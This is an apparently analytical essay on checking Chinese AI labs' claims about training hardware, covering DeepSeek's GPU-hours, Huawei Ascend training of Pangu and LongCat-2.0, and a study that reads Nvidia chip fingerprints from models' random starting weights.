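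The total was only 5 per cent of V3's, on a quarter as many chips. This makes it somewhat less likely that DeepSeek had held the figure back to hide a larger fleet, as Patel and colleagues suspected, though DeepSeek decided what to include. The total covers only H800 hours, so it leaves out the preparatory work that DeepSeek said it did on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion weights.

An and colleagues, who are DeepSeek engineers, wrote about a cluster of 10,000 A100s in 2024, before the disclosure that Reuters described as the first time the lab had acknowledged owning them. The disclosure added that DeepSeek tried out ideas on these older chips, which the V3 report does not mention, and moved to H800s for the large runs. The chips it named for a final run were therefore not all the chips used to develop the model.

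### Why a lab with many chips might train on few

DeepSeek could easily have had a fleet of 50,000 GPUs and used 2,048 for a training run, especially if it shared the fleet with High-Flyer and kept it at several sites. Patel and colleagues pointed out that other AI labs have far more GPUs than they commit to one training run, partly because it is hard to put them all at one site. The chips in a run must exchange data quickly at every step, so GPUs in another city are of little use.

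If Patel and colleagues were right, only about 10,000 of the chips were H800s, and V3's run used a fifth of those. Adding H20s would have slowed the run, because every chip has to finish its share of a step before the next step can begin, and the H20 calculates much more slowly than the H800.

Serving users also takes many chips. DeepSeek runs the finished V3 on H800s, and its smallest setup uses 32 GPUs to process the user's text and 320 to generate the answer. The 2,048-chip training cluster could hold only five such setups. DeepSeek would have needed more chips than that to serve many users and train its next model at the same time.

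The 10,000 H800s alone could have done the work reported for V3 in 12 days, or about 3 per cent of a year. A small final run is therefore very weak evidence of a small fleet, and a large fleet is little reason to doubt that the final run was small.

### What Nvidia's records add

Nvidia's documents might have provided an independent check on V3's GPU-hours. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about records the committee had obtained from the company. He said that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and quoted internal reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

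That sentence appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's technical report. Another phrase Moolenaar quoted from the records, about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", is in the report's introduction. Nvidia's staff therefore seem to have copied DeepSeek's figure rather than measured it, so the records are not a second source for the 2.788 million.

The letter is still of some use, because Nvidia's engineers repeated the figure among themselves and, if they worked closely with DeepSeek, had a better chance than most outsiders of noticing if it was false. But they may not have seen the cluster, and a supplier has little reason to question a customer's success with its chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, the documents cover Nvidia's activities from 2024, the year of the run. Support requests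 or performance logs from that period could show how many GPUs DeepSeek was using, but Moolenaar's letter quotes no such data.

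## Testing claims of training on Huawei and other Chinese chips

DeepSeek's critics suspected it of having better American chips than it reported. Several Chinese companies have since claimed to have trained a model on Chinese chips, usually Huawei's Ascend, without Nvidia hardware. The same methods can test these claims, but the arithmetic is rougher because published speeds for Ascend chips differ, and "trained" can mean several things.

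### What "trained on Ascend" can mean

In the fullest sense, "trained on Ascend" means that the lab started from random weights and did all of the pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The phrase could also describe taking a finished model and training it further on Ascend, which needs far less computing power. DeepSeek's final tuning of V3 took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, so a lab that did only that stage on Ascend would have done less than a five-hundredth of the computation there.

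"Pre-trained on Ascend" doesn't always mean trained from scratch on those chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models on a CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. This included "continued pre-training", in which an already trained model is trained on more text, here mostly from one specialised field.

A lab may also have trained only a small model on Ascend chips, or may use them only to run finished models. Running a model requires no backward pass and much less traffic between chips than training does, so it is weak evidence that the chips could have trained the model.

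A reader can put these questions to any such claim:

- Did the run start from random weights?
- Which chip did the lab use, and how many?
- How many chip-hours did the run take, or how many tokens and days?
- What was the utilisation, and against which rated speed?
- What broke, and how often?
- Which software did the lab use?
- Did the engineers solve problems that only this chip has?

### Pangu Ultra

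Huawei's Pangu team has answered more of these questions than anyone else. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion weights, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for its AI chips), and reports utilisation of over 52 per cent. Each server held eight NPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and a 200-gigabit network connected the servers. The memory size fits the Ascend 910B, since the 910C has 128 gigabytes.

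Several of these figures can be checked against each other. The team ran 128 copies of the model, split each into eight pipeline stages and split each stage over eight chips, and 128 × 8 × 8 is 8,192. It also gave a formula for the share of time that chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and drains:

idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + pieces of work per copy)

A training step used 2,048 texts for most of the run, or 16 for each copy of the model. With eight stages, the formula gives an idle share of 7/23, or 30.4 per cent, and Huawei reported 30.45. The team then gave each chip six thin slices of the model to work on in turn instead of one thick one. That multiplies the pieces of work by six, so the idle share falls to 7/103, or 6.8 per cent, which matches the paper. Huawei mistakenly called the rise in utilisation from 43 to 52 per cent a 9 per cent relative improvement, when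 it is nine percentage points, or about 21 per cent in relative terms.

The length of the run depends on the chip's rated speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates a CloudMatrix 384 at 230.4 petaflops in 16-bit numbers, or 600 teraflops for each 910C and 300 for each of the two 910Bs inside it. The rating is cautious, since McGuire put the 910C much closer to the H100's 989 teraflops. By the rule of thumb used for V3, Pangu Ultra needed 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. At 52 per cent of 300 teraflops, that takes about 19 million NPU-hours, or 97 days on 8,192 chips, which is long but believable.

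A utilisation of 52 per cent is plausible, even though it is higher than Meta's 38 to 43 per cent on H100s. Slower chips are easier to keep busy because the network has more time to deliver data to them. ByteDance reached 55 per cent on A100s, which are about as fast as a 910B on this rating.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

A month later the team published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes a model much closer to DeepSeek-V3. The model has 718 billion weights, with 39 billion active for each token, compared with V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. The team trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported a speed of 1.46 million tokens a second and 30 per cent utilisation.

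Huawei chose the model's shape by simulating about 10,000 designs on the 910B. One of the eight fastest had V3's layer count, width and number of experts. The winner had the same 61 layers and 256 experts but represented each token with 7,680 numbers instead of 7,168. According to the team, Ascend chips are fast at calculation relative to moving data, so a wider model makes better use of them because it adds more calculation than data movement.

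The reported speed agrees with the paper's other figures. One copy of the model took 8 × 16 = 128 chips, so 48 copies would take 6,144, which fits Huawei's "6K". The formula above gives the reported idle shares, 18.98 and 10.49 per cent, if each copy handled 64 pieces of work per step. Each piece was two texts, and if each text had 4,096 tokens, as in V3's training, the 48 copies processed 25.2 million tokens per step. At the measured 17.2 seconds per step, that is 1.46 million tokens a second. Huawei gave these numbers in separate places for separate purposes, so inventing them all and making them agree would have taken some care.

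The utilisation is harder to reproduce. At 1.46 million tokens a second, the rule of thumb gives each chip about 56 trillion useful operations a second. Counting attention comparisons as generously as possible raises this to about 70 trillion. If these figures are 30 per cent of the maximum, the chip's rated speed is between 185 and 235 teraflops, well below 300. Either Huawei counted operations that this estimate leaves out, or it used a lower rating, or the true utilisation was nearer 20 per cent. None of these would make the claim about Ascend false.

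Training was much slower on Huawei's chips than on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 H800s processed about 3.2 million tokens a second, so each H800 processed as many tokens as 6.5 Ascend chips did on a model of similar size. At the speed of Huawei's cluster, which had three times as many chips, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 117 days.

### Which fixes would be pointless on Nvidia hardware

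The Pangu papers describe dozens of optimisations, many of which would have been just as useful on Nvidia chips. The team sent tokens between servers in one step and to the right expert within a server in another, much as DeepSeek did. It also claimed to overlap 95 per cent of communication with calculation. It rejected DualPipe because that method needs a second copy of the weights, which takes up a larger share of the memory on a chip with 64 gigabytes than on an H800 with 80.

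| Fix | Reason on Ascend | On Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix sizes in multiples of 256 | The chip's matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 | Harmless, and common: V3's 7,168 is also a multiple of 256 |
| Two-step exchange of tokens between experts | Links inside a server are faster than the network | Useful |
| Moving intermediate results to the server's memory | Only 64 GB per chip | Useful, but less urgent |
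| Reordering jobs and tying them to particular CPU cores | The chip waits for the server's CPU to issue work | Sometimes useful |
| Merged routines for attention, the experts and communication | Fewer launches and memory accesses | Huawei's versions would not run |

The most telling fixes address a host-bound system, in which the AI chip sits idle because the server's ordinary processor (CPU) can't issue instructions fast enough. The team delayed some small jobs that needed the CPU, scheduled a long calculation in front of them, and used an Ascend feature that lets the CPU queue tasks ahead of time. By the team's breakdown, these changes raised utilisation by about a fifth of its starting value, more than any other group of fixes, including the overlapping of communication. Nvidia clusters can have this problem too, but engineers rarely have to prioritise it.

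The merged routines are also strong evidence, because they are Ascend programs. One, for attention, uses a fixed 2,048-by-2,048 template so that the chip doesn't have to build a large table for every text. Nvidia users have equivalents that others wrote years ago. Over a year later, *SLAI T-Rex* still devotes a large part of its work on training to analysing, merging and rewriting Ascend routines, which suggests that this work was needed.

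Huawei sells Ascend chips and wrote that the model and system would be available to its commercial customers, so it had an obvious reason to make Ascend look good, especially when choosing which utilisation to report. But its customers can run the same software and would notice if it failed. The two papers are good evidence that Huawei trained very large models on thousands of Ascend chips. They are weaker evidence that another lab could have done the same, because Huawei's team had help from the chip's designers.

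### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

At the end of June 2025 Huawei released a smaller open-weight model, Pangu Pro MoE, with 72 billion parameters. Within days an anonymous group, HonestAGI, published a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba.

HonestAGI's test measured how widely the weights in each layer's attention matrices spread around their average, giving one curve across the layers for each type of matrix. The group argued that further training leaves these curves mostly intact, so they could help show whether one model was derived from another. It found a correlation of 0.927 between the curves of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B, where 1 is a perfect match, and concluded that Huawei had not trained its model from scratch.

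Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to Reuters, it said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that the team had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. It also described Pangu Pro MoE as the first model of its kind built entirely on Ascend chips.

HonestAGI's test was weak because it discarded nearly all the information in the weights. Two models with the same number of layers and similar training may well have similar curves without sharing any starting values. The strength of the evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high as 0.927, and the paper compared too few pairs to show this. Developers who tried the method on other models reported correlations above 0.8 for pairs that nobody suspected of copying. If unrelated models often score that high, the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.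 An anonymous author who claimed to work at Noah's Ark Lab then posted a longer accusation, which outsiders could not verify either.

The dispute was about where the weights came from, and resolving it would not have shown which chip Huawei used. If HonestAGI was right, Huawei could still have done all its own training on Ascend, but starting from weights that Alibaba had trained on other hardware. "Built entirely on Ascend" would then have been true only of the later stage. This is why the question about random starting weights comes first in the list above.

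### GLM-Image

Zhipu released the image generator GLM-Image in January 2026. In their joint announcement, Zhipu and Huawei named Ascend servers and Huawei's MindSpore software. Zhipu claimed in a later job advertisement that it had trained the model "entirely" on Chinese chips, as translated in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026).

GLM-Image has 16 billion weights, which Wu and colleagues think is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest models. Some headlines nevertheless presented the release as the end of the lab's dependence on American chips. According to Zhipu's model card, the nine-billion-weight part that plans the picture started from an existing Zhipu language model, GLM-4-9B. Unless Zhipu had trained that older model on Chinese chips too, the word "entirely" in the advertisement can only refer to what the lab did after that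 point.

Zhipu's large language models seem to have been trained on Nvidia chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report on the Unemployment Labs study, noted that the newest Zhipu model examined still showed traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips. A lab can train an image model on Ascend and its main models on Nvidia, and mention only the Ascend model when hiring.

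### LongCat-2.0

The most ambitious claim came from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. On 30 June 2026 it announced LongCat-2.0, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of them active per token. Meituan claimed to have done the full pre-training from scratch on Chinese chips, which matches the South China Morning Post's headline, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026).

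Meituan's English model card, *LongCat-2.0*, is vaguer than the coverage. It doesn't mention Huawei or use the word "Chinese". It says the full training run and the deployment were both "built entirely on AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a large group of such chips with fast links between them. Both terms would also fit Google's chips.

The Chinese announcement was more specific. Yang (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* on the news site DoNews, described a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips and a steady speed of over a trillion tokens a day. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributed the 50,000 figure to Meituan's statement, but xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, wrote that the company had not officially stated a number. The first two accounts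 are probably right, since Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own article, also describes more than 50,000 chips working for over a month.

#### Which chip it was

Meituan did not name the chipmaker, but there is strong evidence that it was Huawei. Yang's account of how the engineers handled hardware faults mentions HCCL, the Huawei Collective Communication Library, which moves data between Ascend chips. A lab using another Chinese maker's chips would have no use for it. Soha's article says Meituan developed its own chips, but its use of HCCL is evidence against that.

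Outsiders inferred that the Ascend chips were 910Cs. According to xyzlabs, they based this on network links of 200 gigabits a second and 64 gigabytes of memory per die (one of the two pieces of silicon in a 910C). Neither clue distinguishes the 910C from the 910B, because Huawei's Pangu Ultra cluster had the same network speed and 64 gigabytes per chip. A better clue, from Tabbit's summary, is that Meituan's superpods held up to 48 machines. If each machine had eight chips, as Huawei's servers usually do, a full superpod had 384 chips, the same number as a CloudMatrix 384.

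TechRadar quoted the analyst TP Huang as saying the news ended any doubt that Zhipu and DeepSeek could train on Huawei's newer Atlas 950 superpods. His remark is about what those labs might do next and doesn't show that Meituan used an Atlas 950.

#### Whether the numbers fit

Training on a trillion tokens a day with 48 billion active weights takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Fifty thousand 910Cs at 600 teraflops each could do 3 × 10¹⁹, so their utilisation would have been about 11 per cent. That is low compared with the 30 per cent that Huawei claimed, though not impossible for a team without Huawei's experience. If Meituan counted dies instead of whole chips, the cluster has 25,000 910Cs and the utilisation is 22 per cent. Yang reported that the team had improved utilisation by a factor of 1.5 but gave no starting figure, so the actual utilisation can't be calculated from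 that.

At slightly over a trillion tokens a day, training on the 35 trillion tokens listed on the model card would take about a month, which matches the blog summary. The card's "millions of accelerator-hours" does not match, because 50,000 chips running for 30 days add up to 36 million accelerator-hours. That is 1.5 million accelerator-days, so the writer may have used the wrong unit. Even at full speed, 910Cs would have needed at least 4.7 million accelerator-hours for the run.

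Another test is whether enough chips existed. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Fifty thousand would be a quarter of that, which is a large share for a food-delivery company but doesn't rule out the claim. Other estimates of Huawei's output were higher.

#### Failures and workarounds

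Meituan said more than Huawei about what went wrong. Yang reported that better fault handling had cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent, and that the cluster could shrink or grow when chips dropped out. The team wrote its own versions of some operations so that the same input always gave an identical result, and compared outputs bit by bit to find chips that calculated wrongly. Tabbit adds that the software checked for flipped bits, moved traffic away from broken links, and put repaired links back into use only after a stress test.

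American labs also run into silent errors at this scale, so these measures would make sense on Nvidia clusters too. Still, a team that expects its hardware to calculate reliably doesn't start by rewriting basic operations to prove it. I would expect this kind of detail from engineers who had spent months on an unfamiliar chip, but nobody outside Meituan has confirmed the failure figures.

The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that the claim was hard to verify because the weights were not available at launch. Meituan published them later, according to Tabbit. An Nvidia pattern in the weights' starting values would be strong evidence against the claim that the model was trained without Nvidia chips. Finding no such pattern would only mildly support it, since software can also generate starting values in ways that leave no trace of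 a GPU.

Secondary reports should carry little weight here. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* put the domestic training run at "5 – 6 million" chips, a hundred times the number in other reports, probably because of a confusion over the Chinese unit *wan* (ten thousand), since "5–6 wan" is 50,000 to 60,000. A reader could also take the garbled passage to mean that DeepSeek trained V4 without Nvidia chips, which DeepSeek never claimed.

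### DeepSeek and Ascend

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its unnamed sources said the Chinese authorities had encouraged the lab to use them after the success of R1. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for running the model. The newspaper gave these problems as the main reason the model's planned May release was delayed.

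The Financial Times account relies on anonymous sources, and neither company confirmed it, but it is consistent with the engineering. DeepSeek had built its software around Nvidia chips for years, down to instructions in PTX, and the Pangu papers show how much of such software has to be rewritten for Ascend. Huawei's publication of *Pangu Ultra MoE* in the same month that DeepSeek's model was due doesn't contradict the account, because Huawei's team designed its model around the chip after simulating thousands of alternatives, while DeepSeek would have had to move an existing design and code.

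DeepSeek's April 2026 report on V4 mentions testing some code on Ascend but doesn't name the chip used for training. Some news outlets reported this test as training on Ascend, but DeepSeek's documents don't claim that, and the traces in V4's weights suggest it was trained on Blackwell.

*SLAI T-Rex* shows that others could train V4 further on Huawei's Ascend chips three months after its release. This is evidence of what those chips could do with V4's design by mid-2026, but not of where DeepSeek pre-trained the model.

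### What the job advertisements show

Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI looked for evidence in job advertisements, which labs do not write to describe their models. They collected the advertisements that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba were running in late June 2026. Labs have some reason to be accurate in these advertisements because they have to name the skills each job requires.

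ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models with CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, both Nvidia software. Another ByteDance advertisement gave preference to people who had optimised training, inference or communication on Ascend or Cambricon chips. Wu and colleagues guessed from such cases that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. They named post-training and small models such as GLM-Image as exceptions.

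Wu and colleagues called this their best guess, and it depends more on judgement than on counting. Job advertisements show which skills a company lacks. A lab whose engineers already know CUDA well may not ask for it, and one that asks for Ascend experience may only be planning to use the chips. Meituan was not among the six companies, and it announced LongCat-2.0 a week after the advertisements were collected. If its claim is true, Meituan is an exception that Wu and colleagues could not have included.

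Wu and colleagues also found a DeepSeek advertisement for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, where the US official said the lab's Blackwells were. The advertisement supports the official's claim about the location but doesn't show which chips are there. They found nothing about foreign cloud computing, which would let a Chinese lab use Nvidia chips outside China.

### Motives on both sides

A Chinese lab has several reasons to overstate its use of domestic chips. The government wants the country to be self-sufficient, state-owned companies are important customers, and investors respond, as they did when DeepSeek mentioned "next-generation domestic chips". Zhipu has had an extra reason since January 2025, when the United States put it on a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can sell to it. Claiming to have used Huawei's Ascend chips can also hide the use of restricted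 Nvidia chips. These motives make a lab more likely to claim, without supporting detail, that it trained on Chinese chips when it did so only partly or not at all.

An invented example shows how much engineering detail matters. Suppose a reader thinks that one large Chinese model in ten had its full pre-training on domestic chips. A lab that did this would announce it with probability 0.9, and a lab that used Ascend only for some later stage would make the same announcement with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises the probability from 10 to 33 per cent. If the lab then describes faults and fixes specific to Ascend at the scale of the full run, which an honest lab might do with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, the probability rises to 75 per cent. I would use roughly these numbers for LongCat-2.0, though nobody knows the final 0.1 well.

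An outsider can look for evidence against a claim of all-Chinese training in several ways. The stated chips may be too few or too slow to process the stated number of tokens, though LongCat-2.0 passes this test. The weights may contain a pattern associated with Nvidia hardware even though the lab claims to have started from random values on Ascend. Purchase or rental records may show that the lab was using a large Nvidia cluster when the model was trained, though it could have trained that model on other machines. Engineers with Ascend machines can also run the published software on a small part of the model, and a speed far below the lab's figure would be a reason for doubt.

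A lab's denial that it used foreign chips is harder to refute, because that takes evidence that it did use them. Neither Ascend code in a technical report nor a successful test on Huawei's hardware shows that the lab had no Nvidia chips. A lab could settle most of this by publishing training logs with the chip's name, the time of each step and the failures, or by letting an outside auditor see the cluster during a run. For the Chinese models discussed here, the public evidence consists of the labs' own accounts, leaks from unnamed people and whatever the weights contain.

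## Checking a report against the released weights

Outsiders can't inspect a lab's cluster, but they can examine the weights of any open model. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit group Unemployment Labs, published a study that uses the weights to work out which chip generated a model's random starting values. He matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already reported that DeepSeek had several thousand Blackwells, and US officials had made similar allegations, but neither The Information nor the officials had published technical evidence.

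### How the chip affects the starting values

Before training begins, software gives every weight a random starting value. If all the weights in a layer started equal, they would receive the same corrections and learn the same thing. A generator calculates these random-looking numbers from an input called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the software framework that most labs use to build models on Nvidia chips, uses a generator called Philox on GPUs.

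A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by splitting the work among parallel threads. Each thread calculates its own series of numbers from the seed and its thread number, then writes them at intervals equal to the number of threads. In DePue's simplified example with 48 threads, thread 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads and the same seed, thread 1 calculates the same numbers but writes them to positions 1, 41 and 81.

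| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 40 | Worker 40, first number | Worker 40, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The first 40 positions are the same either way, and all later ones differ. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, adds that only 6 per cent of the values are in the same place in DePue's version of the example.

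On a real chip, PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each SM when there are enough weights to fill. The H100, H200 and H800 have 132 SMs and run 270,336 threads, the B200 and B300 have 148 SMs and run 303,104, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 SMs and run 311,296. Anyone who recovers the seed and the number of threads can tell which of these groups of chips produced a model's starting values.

### What training leaves behind

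Training changes weights by adding small corrections, over roughly 235,000 steps in V3's case, but some weights barely change. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and labs usually reserve some rows for tokens they may need later. If a token never appears in the training text, training doesn't correct its row, and the published file still contains the starting values. V3's file contains 57,344 of these values, equivalent to eight full rows of 7,168 numbers.

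Training changes the other weights but doesn't completely erase their starting values. A weight's final value is its starting value plus all the corrections, although training software often shrinks the starting value along the way. Owen quotes DePue's description of the result as a "weak but measurable relationship". It is too weak to see in a single weight, but it shows up across many of them. If two lists of N random numbers are unrelated, their correlation will typically differ from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. A correlation of 0.005 would be invisible on a chart, but it would be 50 times as large as chance would typically produce, or "50 sigma".

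*SeedPrints* (2025), a paper on tracing where language models come from, gives separate evidence that starting values have lasting effects. An untrained model assigns higher probabilities to some tokens than others purely because of its random weights. In experiments on models similar to Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, these biases stayed measurable throughout training and could be used to distinguish models that started from different seeds. The method examines a model's outputs and provides no information about chips, so it supports only the first half of DePue's argument, that training doesn't erase the starting point.

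### The search

DePue did not know which seeds the labs had used, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the ones that best matched the traces in each model. He then tested each winning combination, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search, where a combination that had won by luck would have failed.

With six trillion attempts, some wrong combinations will look good by chance. DePue estimated that the best of them would reach about 8 sigma. This is reasonable, since √(2 ln N), a standard approximation for the highest of N random results, gives 7.7. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reported was 20 sigma, so chance is not a serious explanation. But a high sigma does not rule out a different chip with the same number of threads.

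DePue also ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, reports that V3 and V4-Flash turned out to have the same seed, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it built V4's training software on V3's. The shared seed also allowed a clean comparison between chips. An H100 reproduced all of V3's surviving values, but a B300 could not. Of the 469 V4-Flash rows DePue had selected, the B300 reproduced 445 bit for bit and the H100 reproduced none. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

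The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) that 16 of the other 24 rows were highly correlated with the B300's output and that training had partly changed the remaining eight.

For Moonshot's Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 surviving rows. Soha describes the match as a very high correlation, a looser standard than the bit-for-bit match for V4-Flash. Thirteen rows are also a much smaller sample than 469, but each row contains thousands of numbers, so an accidental match is still practically impossible.

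### The six models and the rest

| Model | Lab | Released | SMs | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows, bit for bit |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | None reported |
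| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | 13 of 13 rows |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

Earlier models from all four labs match Hopper. DeepSeek's change came between V3 and V4, and Moonshot's between Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and K3. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, the INT4 model, before K2.5, so it chose a format that suits older chips during its Hopper period. MiniMax's M2.7 matched Hopper in April 2026, and its M3 matched Blackwell in June. Ant Group's change came between Ling-3.0-flash in August and Ling-3.1-flash in October.

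DeepSeek released its two V4 models together, but they have different SM counts. If both readings are right, the lab used two kinds of Blackwell system. It must also have had the chips by early 2026, since training V4-Pro probably took at least two months and post-training came after that. This fits The Information's report from the previous December.

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper rather than Blackwell. He found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which gives some support to the company's claim that it trained the model on Chinese chips.

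### From starting values to training

The pattern comes from generating the starting values, a short job at the very beginning. A lab could do that on a Blackwell system, save the values and train the model on something else. For example, an engineering team might write and test its code on a few new chips, then move the model to a larger Hopper cluster. DePue doesn't claim to have proved that Blackwell chips did the training.

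DePue's test on known cases gives some evidence about how often this happens. He tested 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and his readings agreed with them in every case. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and DePue's method found 152 SMs, which matches that hardware.

DePue presents the 24 agreements as a check that the method works, but they also suggest that labs usually generate a model's starting values and train it on the same generation of chip. The developers had named the chips they trained on, while the method identifies the chips that generated the starting values. If labs used different generations for the two jobs one time in eight, the chance of 24 agreements in a row would be only 4 per cent. But labs that disclose their hardware may not be typical. A lab that has few Blackwells, or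 can only rent them abroad, has more reason to move a model between clusters than a lab with a large cluster of its own.

A later model can also inherit the pattern. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with more post-training. The six models may therefore come from only five large training runs.

Inherited weights can also hide the use of Blackwell chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the lab's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot seems to have used newer chips to add that part to an existing model. If it had only trained the old weights further, the model would have matched Hopper even if all the later work had taken place on Blackwell. When a model builds on an older one, a match with Hopper is therefore weak evidence of which chips the lab was using at release.

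Financial Express concluded from the study that labs had trained most of the models on a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell, but DePue described only K2.7-Code that way.

### The AMD alternative

AMD's MI300X could produce the same pattern. It has 304 compute units, AMD's equivalent of SMs, but an operator can configure it so that software sees only 148 or 152. DePue tried this on a real MI300X and got the Blackwell layouts. His test of K3 on a GB200 therefore doesn't prove that Moonshot used Nvidia chips.

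For V4-Flash, he found a way to tell the two makers apart. Nvidia and AMD chips round one of the calculations slightly differently, so a small share of the starting values differ. Of the 377 surviving values where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them. The test was inconclusive for the other five models.

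DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those five, because a lab would have had to set up all the chips that generated the starting values in the same unusual way, with half of each chip switched off or each chip split in two, and would have had little reason to do so. V4-Pro's sister model, which the same lab released at the same time, is further evidence against AMD because it definitely matches Nvidia. Such evidence is harder to find for MiniMax-M3 or Ling-3.1-flash. Whether the chips came from Nvidia or AMD would make little difference to the policy debate, because the United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China.

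### Models without a trace

DePue could not recover a pattern from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though he had found one of the clearest in V4-Flash. The method works only if the lab used PyTorch's usual GPU generator and the starting values survived. A lab can fail to meet these conditions without trying to hide anything, for example by generating the values on a CPU or using different software.

V4.1-Flash is a reason not to read too much into the result for LongCat-2.0. A missing Nvidia pattern is weaker evidence the more often the method misses models that started on Nvidia chips. The invented figures in the section on Chinese chips gave a 75 per cent probability that Meituan had done the full pre-training on domestic hardware. Finding no pattern raises that to 86 per cent if the method misses half of such models, and to 94 per cent if it misses one in five.

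A lab could now deliberately hide which chips it used. Overwriting the unused rows with new random numbers would be easy, but the weak correlation in the remaining weights would be harder to remove because it is spread across the whole model. The simplest approach would be to fill a new model with starting values in another chip's layout before training. For example, a lab with Blackwells could use the Hopper layout. This is possible because software can calculate the layout for any number of threads on any computer, which is also how DePue could search so many combinations.

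This makes a Blackwell reading stronger evidence than a Hopper reading. A lab had no reason to fake a Blackwell pattern, because those are the chips it would want to hide. It might have a reason to fake a Hopper pattern, although the method was not public when the labs released the models in the study. Hopper readings for models trained after November 2026 will deserve more suspicion than those for V3 or Kimi K2.

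### How many Blackwells

Tom's Hardware wrote that the researchers had also worked out roughly how many cards the labs used. DePue estimated these counts with the arithmetic used earlier for V3, because the fingerprint does not show how many chips were in the cluster. He assumed 35 per cent utilisation and a training run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. He also assumed that the same chips generated the starting values and did the training.

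| Model | Fewest GPUs | Best estimate | Most GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
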